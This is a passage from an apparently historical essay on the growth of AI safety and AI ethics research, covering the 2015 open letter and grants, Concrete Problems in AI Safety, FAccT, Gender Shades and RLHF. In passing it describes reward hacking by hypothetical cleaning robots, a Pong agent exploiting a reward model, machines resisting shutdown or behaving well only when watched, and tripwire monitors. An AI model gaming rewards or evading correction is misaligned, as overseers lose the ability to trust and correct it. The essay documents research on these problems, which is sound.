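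The text does not mention superintelligence, extinction or an intelligence explosion, although the guests had just spent an afternoon discussing them. It also contains no date for human-level AI and no call to slow down. A researcher could therefore sign it while thinking Bostrom's fears absurd. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, were sceptical of such fears and signed it. Yudkowsky signed as well. The word "pitfalls" worked as a boundary object, since Yudkowsky could read it as including the end of humanity and an engineer as including a car that brakes too late.

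The letter also presented the subject as one that already belonged to AI researchers, describing work on AI's social benefits as an expansion of their field and citing the AAAI panel as an earlier example. Frickel and Gross had observed that movements often claim distinguished forerunners. The panel was a bold choice, given its scepticism, but two of its leaders had now signed the letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had helped to found, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. By the time AAAI printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine, nearly 7,000 people had signed.

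The more contentious material went into an attachment. In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark began with jobs, liability, weapons and privacy. They then divided the technical work into four parts:

- verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity: making sure that a system which meets them doesn't still behave badly;
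- security: preventing outsiders from manipulating it;
- control: keeping people able to correct it once it is running.

Their example of a failure of validity came from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again.

Russell and his co-writers then went through the same four headings for much more capable systems, presenting MIRI's problems as advanced cases of ordinary ones. They treated the Löbian obstacle as a difficulty in verifying software that modifies itself, and a machine's resistance to being switched off as a problem of control. Superintelligence and MIRI's name appeared only just before the conclusion, so readers who stopped halfway would have found a sensible list of tasks for computer scientists, economists and lawyers.

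### The first grants

Musk announced a $10 million gift to the institute on 15 January, saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". By his account, the researchers' support prompted the gift. But he was already an adviser to CSER and had publicly voiced fears about AI, so he might well have given without the letter. The gift was very large for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each.

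The Future of Life Institute promised expert peer review like that of the big American science funders, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 projects and announced awards of about $7 million, though its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page lists $6.5 million. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes every project. The projects divide by main subject as follows.

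| Main subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, secure and explainable systems | 9 | Extending a tool that checks the safety of software in cars and aircraft |
| Human preferences, ethical rules and oversight | 9 | Inferring what people want by watching what they do |
| Human-level or smarter AI | 9 | Mathematical models of an agent that lets its programmers correct it |
| Economy, law, weapons and professional conduct | 8 | Deciding who is liable when an autonomous system does harm |
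| Training for students and researchers | 2 | A summer programme for gifted school pupils |

Some projects could go in more than one row, but moving them wouldn't change the overall picture much. About a quarter of the projects directly addressed human-level or superhuman AI, and four others mentioned it. The topic's share of the money may have been larger. The biggest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on policy for superhuman AI.

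Those nine projects weren't all in MIRI's style. Selman planned to use computational complexity theory to predict whether superhuman intelligence was feasible. Ramana Kumar proposed building toy agents that use partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle. The institute also funded Bas Steunebrink, at a Swiss AI laboratory, who thought the whole approach was mistaken because proofs about self-modifying machines depend on unrealistic assumptions and run into paradoxes. He wanted to let a system make small, reversible changes to itself and test them against experience.

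The applicants also adjusted their vocabulary. The biography of MIRI's Benja Fallenstein for the Puerto Rico conference described "mathematical research on Friendly AI". A few months later, Fallenstein's grant summary described much the same work as a study of "the AI alignment problem".

Most of the money outside Bostrom's centre went to academics who proposed work close to their existing specialities. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, planned to study how a system can notice situations its designers never anticipated, and Manuela Veloso planned to get robots to explain their decisions. This work was useful and gave respected people a stake in the field, but it's hard to know how much was new. A year and a half later, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" safety while continuing what the researchers would have done anyway. Few professors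 would change direction for the funding available, since the three-year projects it had looked at averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost.

There is better evidence that one ally, Open Philanthropy, changed which projects were funded. It had placed Dario Amodei, by then one of its technical advisers, on the Future of Life Institute's review panel. Amodei argued for 11 proposals that would otherwise probably have failed in the first round. Ten advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy also funded roughly eight projects that had ranked too low to receive Musk's money, although the institute might have kept some of these by cutting other grants. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy disclosed many personal ties to applicants. For example, MIRI's director shared a house with two Open Philanthropy analysts.

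The gains in legitimacy are harder to measure. Grantees reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or took part in 87 workshops. Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science, to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals. An official there had approached him partly because of the open letter.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

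The letter had given machine-learning researchers a reason to care about safety, but few problems they could start working on immediately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) supplied five. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and a fourth was at OpenAI, a new AI laboratory that Musk had helped to found. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, the other two, had received grants in 2015. Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano had spent time with MIRI's researchers, so they knew the older arguments well and could restate them for colleagues who had never read Less Wrong.

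"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Most of its examples involve an imaginary cleaning robot.

**Side effects.** Yudkowsky had feared goals that leave out nearly everything people care about. The same omission can occur in a reward function, the formula that scores a learning program's behaviour. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it has no reason to steer around a vase. Designers can't list every vase in the world, so they might subtract a general penalty for change:

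adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (distance between the room's present and original states)

Here λ sets the weight given to change. But the robot would then have a reason to prevent any change, including changes made by the people who live there. Researchers later tried inverse reward design, which treats the given reward as incomplete evidence of what the designer wanted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide for practitioners, credits this method with some success.

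**Reward hacking.** Bostrom had described a superhuman machine that seizes control of its own reward signal. A cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess can do something similar with very little intelligence, by switching off its camera. One possible safeguard is to leave a deliberate loophole that a well-behaved system wouldn't use, and raise an alarm if the system uses it. Tallinn had asked for "tripwires" of this general sort in 2011.

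**Scalable oversight.** Amodei and his co-authors started from the limited time people have to supervise a machine, whereas the older worry was that people couldn't supervise one that understood far more than they did. Suppose a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a dropped phone. Its owner could judge each object correctly but doesn't want to answer a question about every one. The robot must therefore learn from a few of the owner's judgements, perhaps with the help of more readily available signals that usually agree with them. In his 2015 project, Christiano had asked how a system could act as a human operator would have wanted without consulting the operator every time.

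Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that nobody could test a Friendly AI in small steps, since the first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it. Reinforcement learning routinely raises this problem, known as safe exploration, because the program learns by trying actions whose results it doesn't know. A robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Its designers can let it make dangerous mistakes in a simulation, or limit its experiments to actions it can recover from.

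A machine might seem to share its makers' values in familiar conditions but apply them disastrously in new ones. Machine-learning researchers already knew a milder version of this problem, called distributional shift, in which a system meets data unlike its training data and confidently gives wrong answers. A robot trained in an office, for example, could be dangerous in a factory. It needs to detect that its surroundings have changed, and then act cautiously or ask for help.

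This list left out several of MIRI's questions, including how an agent can trust its successor, how it should reason about its own reasoning, and which decision theory it should follow. These questions belong to agent foundations, a line of research that lost standing in the following years. The five problems also don't cover which values a machine should have or how fast it might improve itself. Amodei and his co-authors thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it often made the discussion vague. In practice, the problems on the list were the ones a graduate student could test on a small program.

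Resistance to being switched off was also missing, but it soon returned in a form researchers could test. OpenAI added a few tasks on interruption and oversight to its Gym, a collection of practice environments for learning programs. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) went further with a set of simple grid-like worlds, each containing a safety problem. The researchers scored agents on a visible reward and on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. The two algorithms they tried learned to earn the visible reward quite well but failed when the two measures diverged. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm had a mechanism for such cases. The failures still mattered because machine-learning researchers know how to work on a test that current methods fail.

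"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treated accidents as a different class of problem. That distinction is much easier to defend for security, where somebody intends the harm, than for fairness. The hiring program that rejects women also does unintended harm because it was poorly designed, so it fits the paper's definition of an accident. Nobody tried to shut out fairness researchers as the Edinburgh anatomists had shut out Combe, and those researchers were already organising for themselves. But a newcomer who learned the field from the paper's five problems would have had little reason to think of the hiring program as part of AI safety.

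Many newcomers learned about AI safety through the framing in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A 2021 guide calls the paper a "landmark", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces AI safety with the paper's example of a cleaning robot.

### Objections from AI researchers

Some leading researchers thought this attention was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni, writing in MIT Technology Review in 2016, reported a survey in which most of the AAAI fellows who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, if it ever came.

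Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that the case for concern had never depended on superintelligence being close. In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had similarly argued that a non-negligible risk was enough to justify a modest research budget, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They added that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

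I'd put the weight of Ng's objection elsewhere.

The insurance argument supports early research only if that research helps, and nobody in 2015 knew what superhuman AI would look like. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the grantees, conceded in his project summary that such systems were probably many years off and would probably be designed differently from current ones. He proposed to model when work on distant problems is worth more than work on near ones. The five concrete problems avoided this difficulty because solving them would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

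Other researchers objected mainly to the publicity. Dietterich welcomed the grants on behalf of AAAI and held one himself, but told Etopia News (2015) that a CNET article had spread misleading ideas, including that machines, though less smart than people today, would soon overtake them. Tegmark made a similar point when he announced the grants in the week that a new *Terminator* film opened. He said the danger of the film's scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Researchers who disagreed about superintelligence could still agree that this scenario was not their concern.

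### Lessons from other young fields

Luke Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to work for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, where he continued to study how fields grow. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good histories were available. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases more quickly, and called his findings impressions.

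Two of the cases were warnings: cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. Advocates of cryonics fell out with cryobiologists, and advocates of nanotechnology fell out with chemists. Muehlhauser thought these quarrels had plausibly stunted both fields. They arose partly because the advocates had appealed to the public before doing much technical work, and partly because they had disparaged the scientists. The Singularity Institute had risked the same fate through its twelve years of movement-building and its members' belief that they were unusually rational.

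Bioethics was a warning that a profession can lose authority over a subject it neglects. American doctors had long been the authorities on medical ethics but neglected it, and in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. Philosophers, theologians and others took up the subject, and in the following decades courts and government commissions turned to them for expertise. In Europe, however, medical societies kept their authority. After the Puerto Rico conference, AI researchers behaved more like the European doctors. They accepted that the problem was partly theirs and began to restate it in their own terms.

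Open Philanthropy's grants fit these lessons. It had called the 2015 round the first to explicitly fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it wanted applicants to feel they had spent their time well. It then helped Russell start a research centre at Berkeley, set up fellowships for doctoral students in machine learning, and became a major donor to OpenAI. These are mostly what Muehlhauser called the "obvious" methods of building a field, which he found often work. His study can't have prompted the early grants, since it came out two years after the first of them. It is better evidence that the foundation already believed AI safety had to bring in researchers from neighbouring fields.

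### Would deep learning have changed the agenda anyway?

There is a good case that machine-learning researchers would have taken up safety problems without the campaigners. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) says leading researchers were signing letters about AI's risks at that time because deep learning and related methods had suddenly improved speech recognition, vision and robotics. Ó hÉigeartaigh directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), so he had reason to credit the campaigners instead. Two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were also established topics before the Puerto Rico conference. *AI Safety Gridworlds* traces distributional shift to work from 2009 and safe exploration to a paper from 2014.

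Open Philanthropy found deep learning "somewhat under-represented" in the 2015 grants, which is hard to explain if the agenda simply followed the technology. The likely reason is the size of the grants. Reviewers had advised finalists to ask for less than $100,000, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, so the first round followed the interests of academics who found small grants worth having. Deep learning moved to the centre of the agenda a year later, when people who worked on it at Google Brain and OpenAI helped to write the list.

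MIRI's researchers saw the same advances in machine learning as everyone else but went on proving theorems about ideal agents, so the technology alone didn't determine the research agenda. People's choice of problems also depended a good deal on which colleagues they hoped to convince.

Deep learning probably explains why researchers were willing to listen, and it would have drawn many of them to distributional shift regardless of what anyone said in Puerto Rico. A company that sells speech recognition, for example, loses customers when its product fails in a noisy street. Companies had less commercial reason to work on side effects and scalable oversight in 2016, when hardly anyone owned a robot capable enough to break things in order to finish a task faster. Interest in those two problems came more from people who had spent years worrying about much more powerful machines.

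## 2014 to 2021: AI ethics forms as a separate field

On 12 December 2014, three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at the most popular annual machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS. Earlier that year, President Obama had ordered a review of "big data". The reviewers warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody meant them to, and asked for technical experts to help stop it. This was a better endorsement than the people worried about superhuman AI had received in fourteen years. The workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the event as a response to the reviewers' request.

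The organisers asked how a program could classify people accurately without discriminating, how to define fairness formally, and how to build classifiers that people could easily interpret. Effective altruists, who looked for neglected problems, had little reason to fund work that the White House was already asking for.

### From workshop to conference

The workshop became a yearly event, and other researchers started similar ones on recommender systems and language processing. In February 2018 these groups came together for a two-day conference at New York University's law school. They called it FAT, with an asterisk at the end. As Benthall explains in *Critical reflections on FAT 2018*, the asterisk is a programmer's wildcard, used here to show that the conference covered more than machine learning. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer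 scientists, adopted the conference in 2019, and since 2020 its name has been FAccT.

Organizers expected more than 450 people at the first ACM FAccT meeting, which had only 17 papers and six tutorials. The keynote speakers were a professor of government who ran a data privacy laboratory and a professor of law. One prize went to a mathematical paper on how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair, and another to a case study of software that helps child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen hotline calls. The funders were Google, Facebook, the software company H2O.ai, the MacArthur Foundation and a philanthropic fund for AI ethics and governance, and did not include any of the donors who had built up AI safety.

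Computer scientists wanted to work with lawyers and sociologists because no algorithm can settle which rule of fairness an employer ought to follow. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the employer with the hiring program, and its records count 50 of the men and 30 of the women as qualified. If the program selects 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, it picks 40 men and 24 women. Qualified men and women then have the same chance of being selected, which is how a much-cited 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues defines fairness. But the program selects men far more often than women overall. To equalise those rates, it would have to turn down more qualified men or pick women recorded as unqualified. The records may also be wrong about who is qualified, because they come from a firm that used to reject women.

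*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) sorted the conference's 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic and discipline. Sixty-nine per cent dealt with fairness, and 26 per cent each with transparency and accountability (a paper could count under several headings). About 61 per cent were science or engineering, 30 per cent humanities or social science, and 10 per cent law. The organisers had tried to shift this balance in 2020 by adding separate tracks for law and for the social sciences, plus sessions for criticising the field itself (Shin, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, 2020).

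Only 17 per cent of the papers concerned long-term impact, and the most common subject among these was trust and disinformation. Laufer and colleagues also asked members what other values the conference should take up. One reply was "safety", so at least some members thought their field didn't yet cover it. But only 60 of the 918 people they emailed took part.

The ethics agenda seems to have followed the spread of automated decisions more than the progress of AI, which doesn't fit the theory that research agendas simply follow the technology. The three datasets these researchers used most were tables of census, criminal-justice and credit records. Predicting from a table who will repay a loan doesn't require deep learning, and banks and courts had been making such predictions with simpler statistics for years.

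### *Gender Shades*

The best-known paper from the 2018 conference, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), did concern newer technology. It tested three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that classify a person in a photograph as male or female. Timnit Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division at the time, so she was auditing one of her own employer's products.

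Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, and Gebru first checked the photographs that developers used for testing. In IJB-A, a set released by a US government agency, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin. So they made their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and together covered both ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale.

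The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of the women with darker skin, while no program misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of the men with lighter skin.

A developer could easily have missed a high error rate for women with darker skin, because they made up only 4.4 per cent of the people in the government set that Buolamwini and Gebru checked. A program that got 34.7 per cent of them wrong and 1 per cent of everyone else would have an overall error rate of about 2.5 per cent on that set, which looks respectable. On the parliamentary portraits, where such women are 21.3 per cent of the total, the same program's error rate would be about 8 per cent.

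Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, checked whether the publicity had worked. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on women with darker skin had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original paper hadn't named, still misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of these women, respectively. This is decent evidence that public embarrassment helped, but nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's programs earlier, so they might have been improving too.

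### AIES

Three weeks before the New York meeting, AAAI and ACM held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. Its founders wanted to attract a broad range of researchers, and the call for papers in ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) listed "value alignment", "human-level AI" and "controlling AI" alongside fairness, transparency and the future of work.

AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists work on both AI safety and AI ethics. The sponsors included the Future of Life Institute, IBM, DeepMind and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on extinction risks. Huw Price, a founder of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, chaired the philosophy programme, and Stuart Russell and Bart Selman helped to choose the papers. The opening panel discussed superhuman intelligence before a public audience. The next morning, the economist Jason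 Furman chaired an hour on value alignment, in which Ryan Carey presented work on when a machine that is learning people's wishes might still refuse their corrections. Furman then chaired four talks on bias, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke that afternoon.

More than 300 people came to AIES, and registration sold out. Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who reviewed the meeting for the newsletter AI Matters (2018), found it inspiring but thought the papers were "all over the place", often with little connection to each other. AIES gave both groups a legitimate place to publish, but it didn't get them working on a shared problem.

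### "Near-term" and "long-term"

By then each group needed a name for the other. In a 2015 blog post, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites, Jacob Steinhardt divided the challenges of making AI safe into long-term and short-term ones. Within a few years people were using much the same words for groups of researchers. The risk analyst Seth Baum wrote of "presentists" and "futurists", and Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, wrote of "two seemingly separate communities".

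The labels came with some hostility. Kate Crawford, a founder of the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI, called worries about superhuman machines a distraction from "very real problems" that already existed. On the other side, Bostrom and others suggested that the risks from such machines were far greater than any present concern.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the labels apart. They found four separate distinctions packed into them:

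- **capabilities:** whether the system exists now or would have to be much more advanced;
- **impacts:** whether its effects on society come soon or far in the future;
- **certainty:** how well people understand the problem;
- **extremity:** how large the harm could be.

People often switched distinctions partway through a definition. One career guide defined near-term issues by when society faces them, but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

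If thousands of employers bought the hiring program, everybody would call the problem near-term because the system already exists, but the harm could last for decades. Women who missed out on jobs at 25 would have smaller pensions at 70, and the effect on inequality could outlast all the firms involved. The mechanism is well understood, but the eventual size of the harm isn't, and it could be very large. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers were neglecting the lasting effects of current systems because such problems belonged to neither camp.

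They also thought the labels made people misread each other. Their example was Etzioni's survey on the timing of superintelligence. They argued that he and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now.

Some of the disagreement is moral, though the words "near-term" and "long-term" make it look like a dispute about timing. A person who believes that society should help the worst-off first will probably work on discrimination, however soon superhuman AI arrives. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, which summarised the paper for a wider audience, called the divide "artificial", but clearer definitions wouldn't have removed the moral disagreement.

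### Proposals to join the groups

Baum argued in *AI & Society* that the real opponents of both presentists and futurists were AI researchers who built systems out of intellectual curiosity and gave little thought to the consequences. He said the two camps should therefore work together to change the norms of computer science, find techniques that make any AI more beneficial, and push for policies that cover both present and future systems. He advised campaigners to talk mostly about present systems, because more people were interested in them. This was good tactical advice for futurists, but presentists might have wondered what futurists offered them in return.

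In 2019, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the two sets of problems are connected, because current systems may be early versions of future ones and because the rules and institutions governments set up now will shape how they handle those future systems.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a more limited form of cooperation, based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Judges do this when they reach the same verdict for different reasons. Researchers from both camps could back the same policy, some to protect job applicants and others to prevent a catastrophe, without settling which mattered more. Star and Griesemer had found the same kind of cooperation among the zoologists and amateur collectors at Berkeley.

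These proposals seem to have had little effect. Researchers from both camps kept publishing at AIES, but the conference was older than two of the three papers. The dispute became more public and more bitter in 2023. One weakness was that nearly all the people calling for cooperation came from the side concerned with catastrophic risk. Baum worked on global catastrophes, Ó hÉigeartaigh directed the Cambridge centre on existential risk, and Carina Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Frickel and Gross would call the proposals framing, but the researchers they were meant to recruit already had a conference, funders and a subject of their own.

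### One problem under two names

Baum had hoped for techniques that would serve both camps. The best candidate was explaining why a machine-learning system gives the answers it does, which both camps wanted to know. They didn't use separate terms for this at first, since the 2014 workshop had asked for "interpretable" classifiers. But FAccT treated the subject as part of transparency, and Laufer and colleagues found that "explainability" was the most common topic in that category. Safety researchers came to usually call it "interpretability".

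The most-cited paper in the explainability cluster that Laufer and colleagues identified describes a method called LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. LIME explains a system's decisions without looking inside it. To explain why the hiring program rejected somebody, it makes many slightly altered copies of her application, records how the program scores each one, and fits a simple rule to the results. The rule might show that a two-year gap in employment counted heavily against her. In one test, Ribeiro's team trained a program to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then checked whether students noticed that it relied on the snow once they saw LIME's explanations.

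Transparency at FAccT also included simply disclosing facts about a system. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents in which developers report how well a system works for different groups of people.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to know what the parts of a neural network were computing. In 2020 he and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In* in Distill, an online journal with interactive diagrams. They studied single units in an image-recognition network. For a unit that responded to cars, for example, they generated pictures that activated it as strongly as possible, looked at which photographs activated it, and traced its connections back to earlier units that detected windows and wheels. They tested their interpretation by checking whether these kinds of evidence agreed, and the public did not have to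 be able to understand it.

Neither approach would satisfy the other camp. A rejected applicant can appeal against "you had a gap in employment", but she can do nothing with a diagram of units. Someone who fears a machine that behaves well only while people are watching learns little from LIME, which reports only how the machine behaves. Both camps studied the same kind of neural network, so technology can't explain why they used different tests and reached different readers. A better explanation is that each camp imagined a different person asking the question.

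### *Concrete Problems* and real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) addressed AI safety research from the ethics side. Both were at the AI Now Institute when they wrote the paper. They posted it only at the end of 2023, but it cites nothing later than 2020. They compared each of three problems, from the five that Amodei and colleagues had listed, with a real failure.

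For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, which learn on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. The operator's inattention resembles a problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds* called absent supervision. Uber already had the kind of check on operators that an engineer might propose. Managers could review operators' behaviour after each trip, but "they rarely did so", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car at any time, but he had come to rely on it and wasn't ready to take over.

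Raji and Dobbe also view side effects differently from Amodei and colleagues, who had imagined a designer who doesn't want the vase broken. When Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, a customer sued over the loss of privacy. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies sometimes know about such harms and accept them because other people bear them. They would also count harms that occur before a system runs, such as the low pay of the workers who label its data.

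Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved an important new cancer drug in 2018 based on evidence from 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, Watson didn't change its advice. Raji and Dobbe attribute the project's closure to this, which can't be right, because the centre had broken with IBM by 2017. They are still right that law and hospital practice made the stand-in for the real goal a poor one, in ways that no reward function would reveal.

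Raji and Dobbe also object to judging accidents only by what the designer intended. They want to ask who else should have had a say, and they think researchers should build their list of problems from investigations of real failures. One could fairly reply that the woman would probably have lived if Uber's software had recognised her, whatever the managers were doing. Investigators also can't report on systems that don't exist yet, which most worried several of the people who wrote the original list. But by 2018 there were enough real accidents to check the list against, and few safety researchers had done so. Dobbe repeated the complaint in the title of a 2025 paper, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

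### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru had moved to Google, where she and Mitchell led a team on ethical AI. In 2020 they wrote a paper for FAccT, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with the linguist Emily Bender and several others. It warned that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could harm marginalised people and that users might trust the models too much. It also questioned whether high scores on language tests showed any real understanding.

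Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020) gives both accounts of what followed. Gebru said that Google had asked her to take its employees' names off the paper. Google's managers said that she hadn't allowed enough time for their approval process. When she left in December, she said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts' exit* reports that she was fired for violating the company's code of conduct and security policies, including by copying confidential documents.

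Gebru had helped found the FAccT conference. Its organisers suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, but still accepted company money. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, was also a sponsor. The conference accepted the disputed paper, and one version lists an author named "Shmargaret Scmitchell".

In May three groups that support under-represented researchers also stopped accepting sponsorship from Google. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) wrote that the company had set "a dangerous precedent" for what research is permissible, and urged it to allow work critical of its products. By then Google had reviewed the affair and reportedly changed its rules on publishing research.

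The damage to trust is well documented, but any effect on the research agenda is harder to establish. FAccT had been publishing more on accountability every year since 2018, so research was already turning towards questions of power before Gebru left. The affair did strengthen an older suspicion that companies would fund some questions and not others. Kennedy, in *Social worlds analysis of AI ethics*, argues that firms welcomed research on bias because it led to technical fixes that didn't change their business. *Gender Shades* fits this argument fairly well, because three companies fixed their products and kept selling them. The 2020 paper raised a concern that retraining would not have resolved. It asked whether language models could be too big, at a time when Google was investing heavily in them.

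Gebru responded by changing who funded her research. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promised work "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". Its first funders included the MacArthur and Ford foundations, which had both sponsored FAccT.

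## 2017 to 2022: AI companies and a few donors become the main supporters

While Gebru turned away from company money, many safety researchers took jobs at AI companies. One line of their research became very valuable there. It began as an attempt to train machines to do tasks that nobody can define precisely.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed letting machines learn their objectives from people's choices, because some goals are hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a properly scrambled egg, and a cooking robot rewarded for something measurable, such as how much the egg has moved, might throw it around the kitchen. The paper connected this difficulty to Bostrom's and Russell's worries about machines with the wrong objectives. Christiano and Dario Amodei worked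 at OpenAI, and three of their four co-authors worked at DeepMind.

The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system to produce outputs that people rate as better. It uses two neural networks: an agent, which acts, and a reward model, which predicts how much people will like what the agent does. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent tries things out, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
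2. The software picks pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who says which is better or calls them equal.
3. The software adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the person's choices so far.

The third process relies on a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If the reward model gives clip A a total of *a* points and clip B a total of *b*, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

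e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. Equal totals give a chance of 50 per cent, and totals of 2 and 1 give 73 per cent. If the person then picks B, the software lowers A's score relative to B's, and it makes a bigger change when the prediction was more confident.

The reward model could score behaviour that nobody had watched, so people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. This was a practical approach to scalable oversight, one of the problems that Christiano and Amodei had helped list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. On eight robotics tasks that already had a scoring formula, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the formula. Results on Atari games were weaker, and even with 5,500 comparisons the agent never got past the first level of one game.

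The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, an agent playing the tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it batted the ball back and forth endlessly. The reward model only approximates what people want, and an agent can exploit its errors, so people have to keep judging new behaviour as the agent changes.

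Academics had already trained simpler systems on human ratings. Christiano and colleagues used the same basic approach but made it cheap enough for deep learning. They estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI soon had a product that needed this kind of training. GPT-3, its large language model, was trained to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a customer asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called the prediction objective "misaligned" for this reason.

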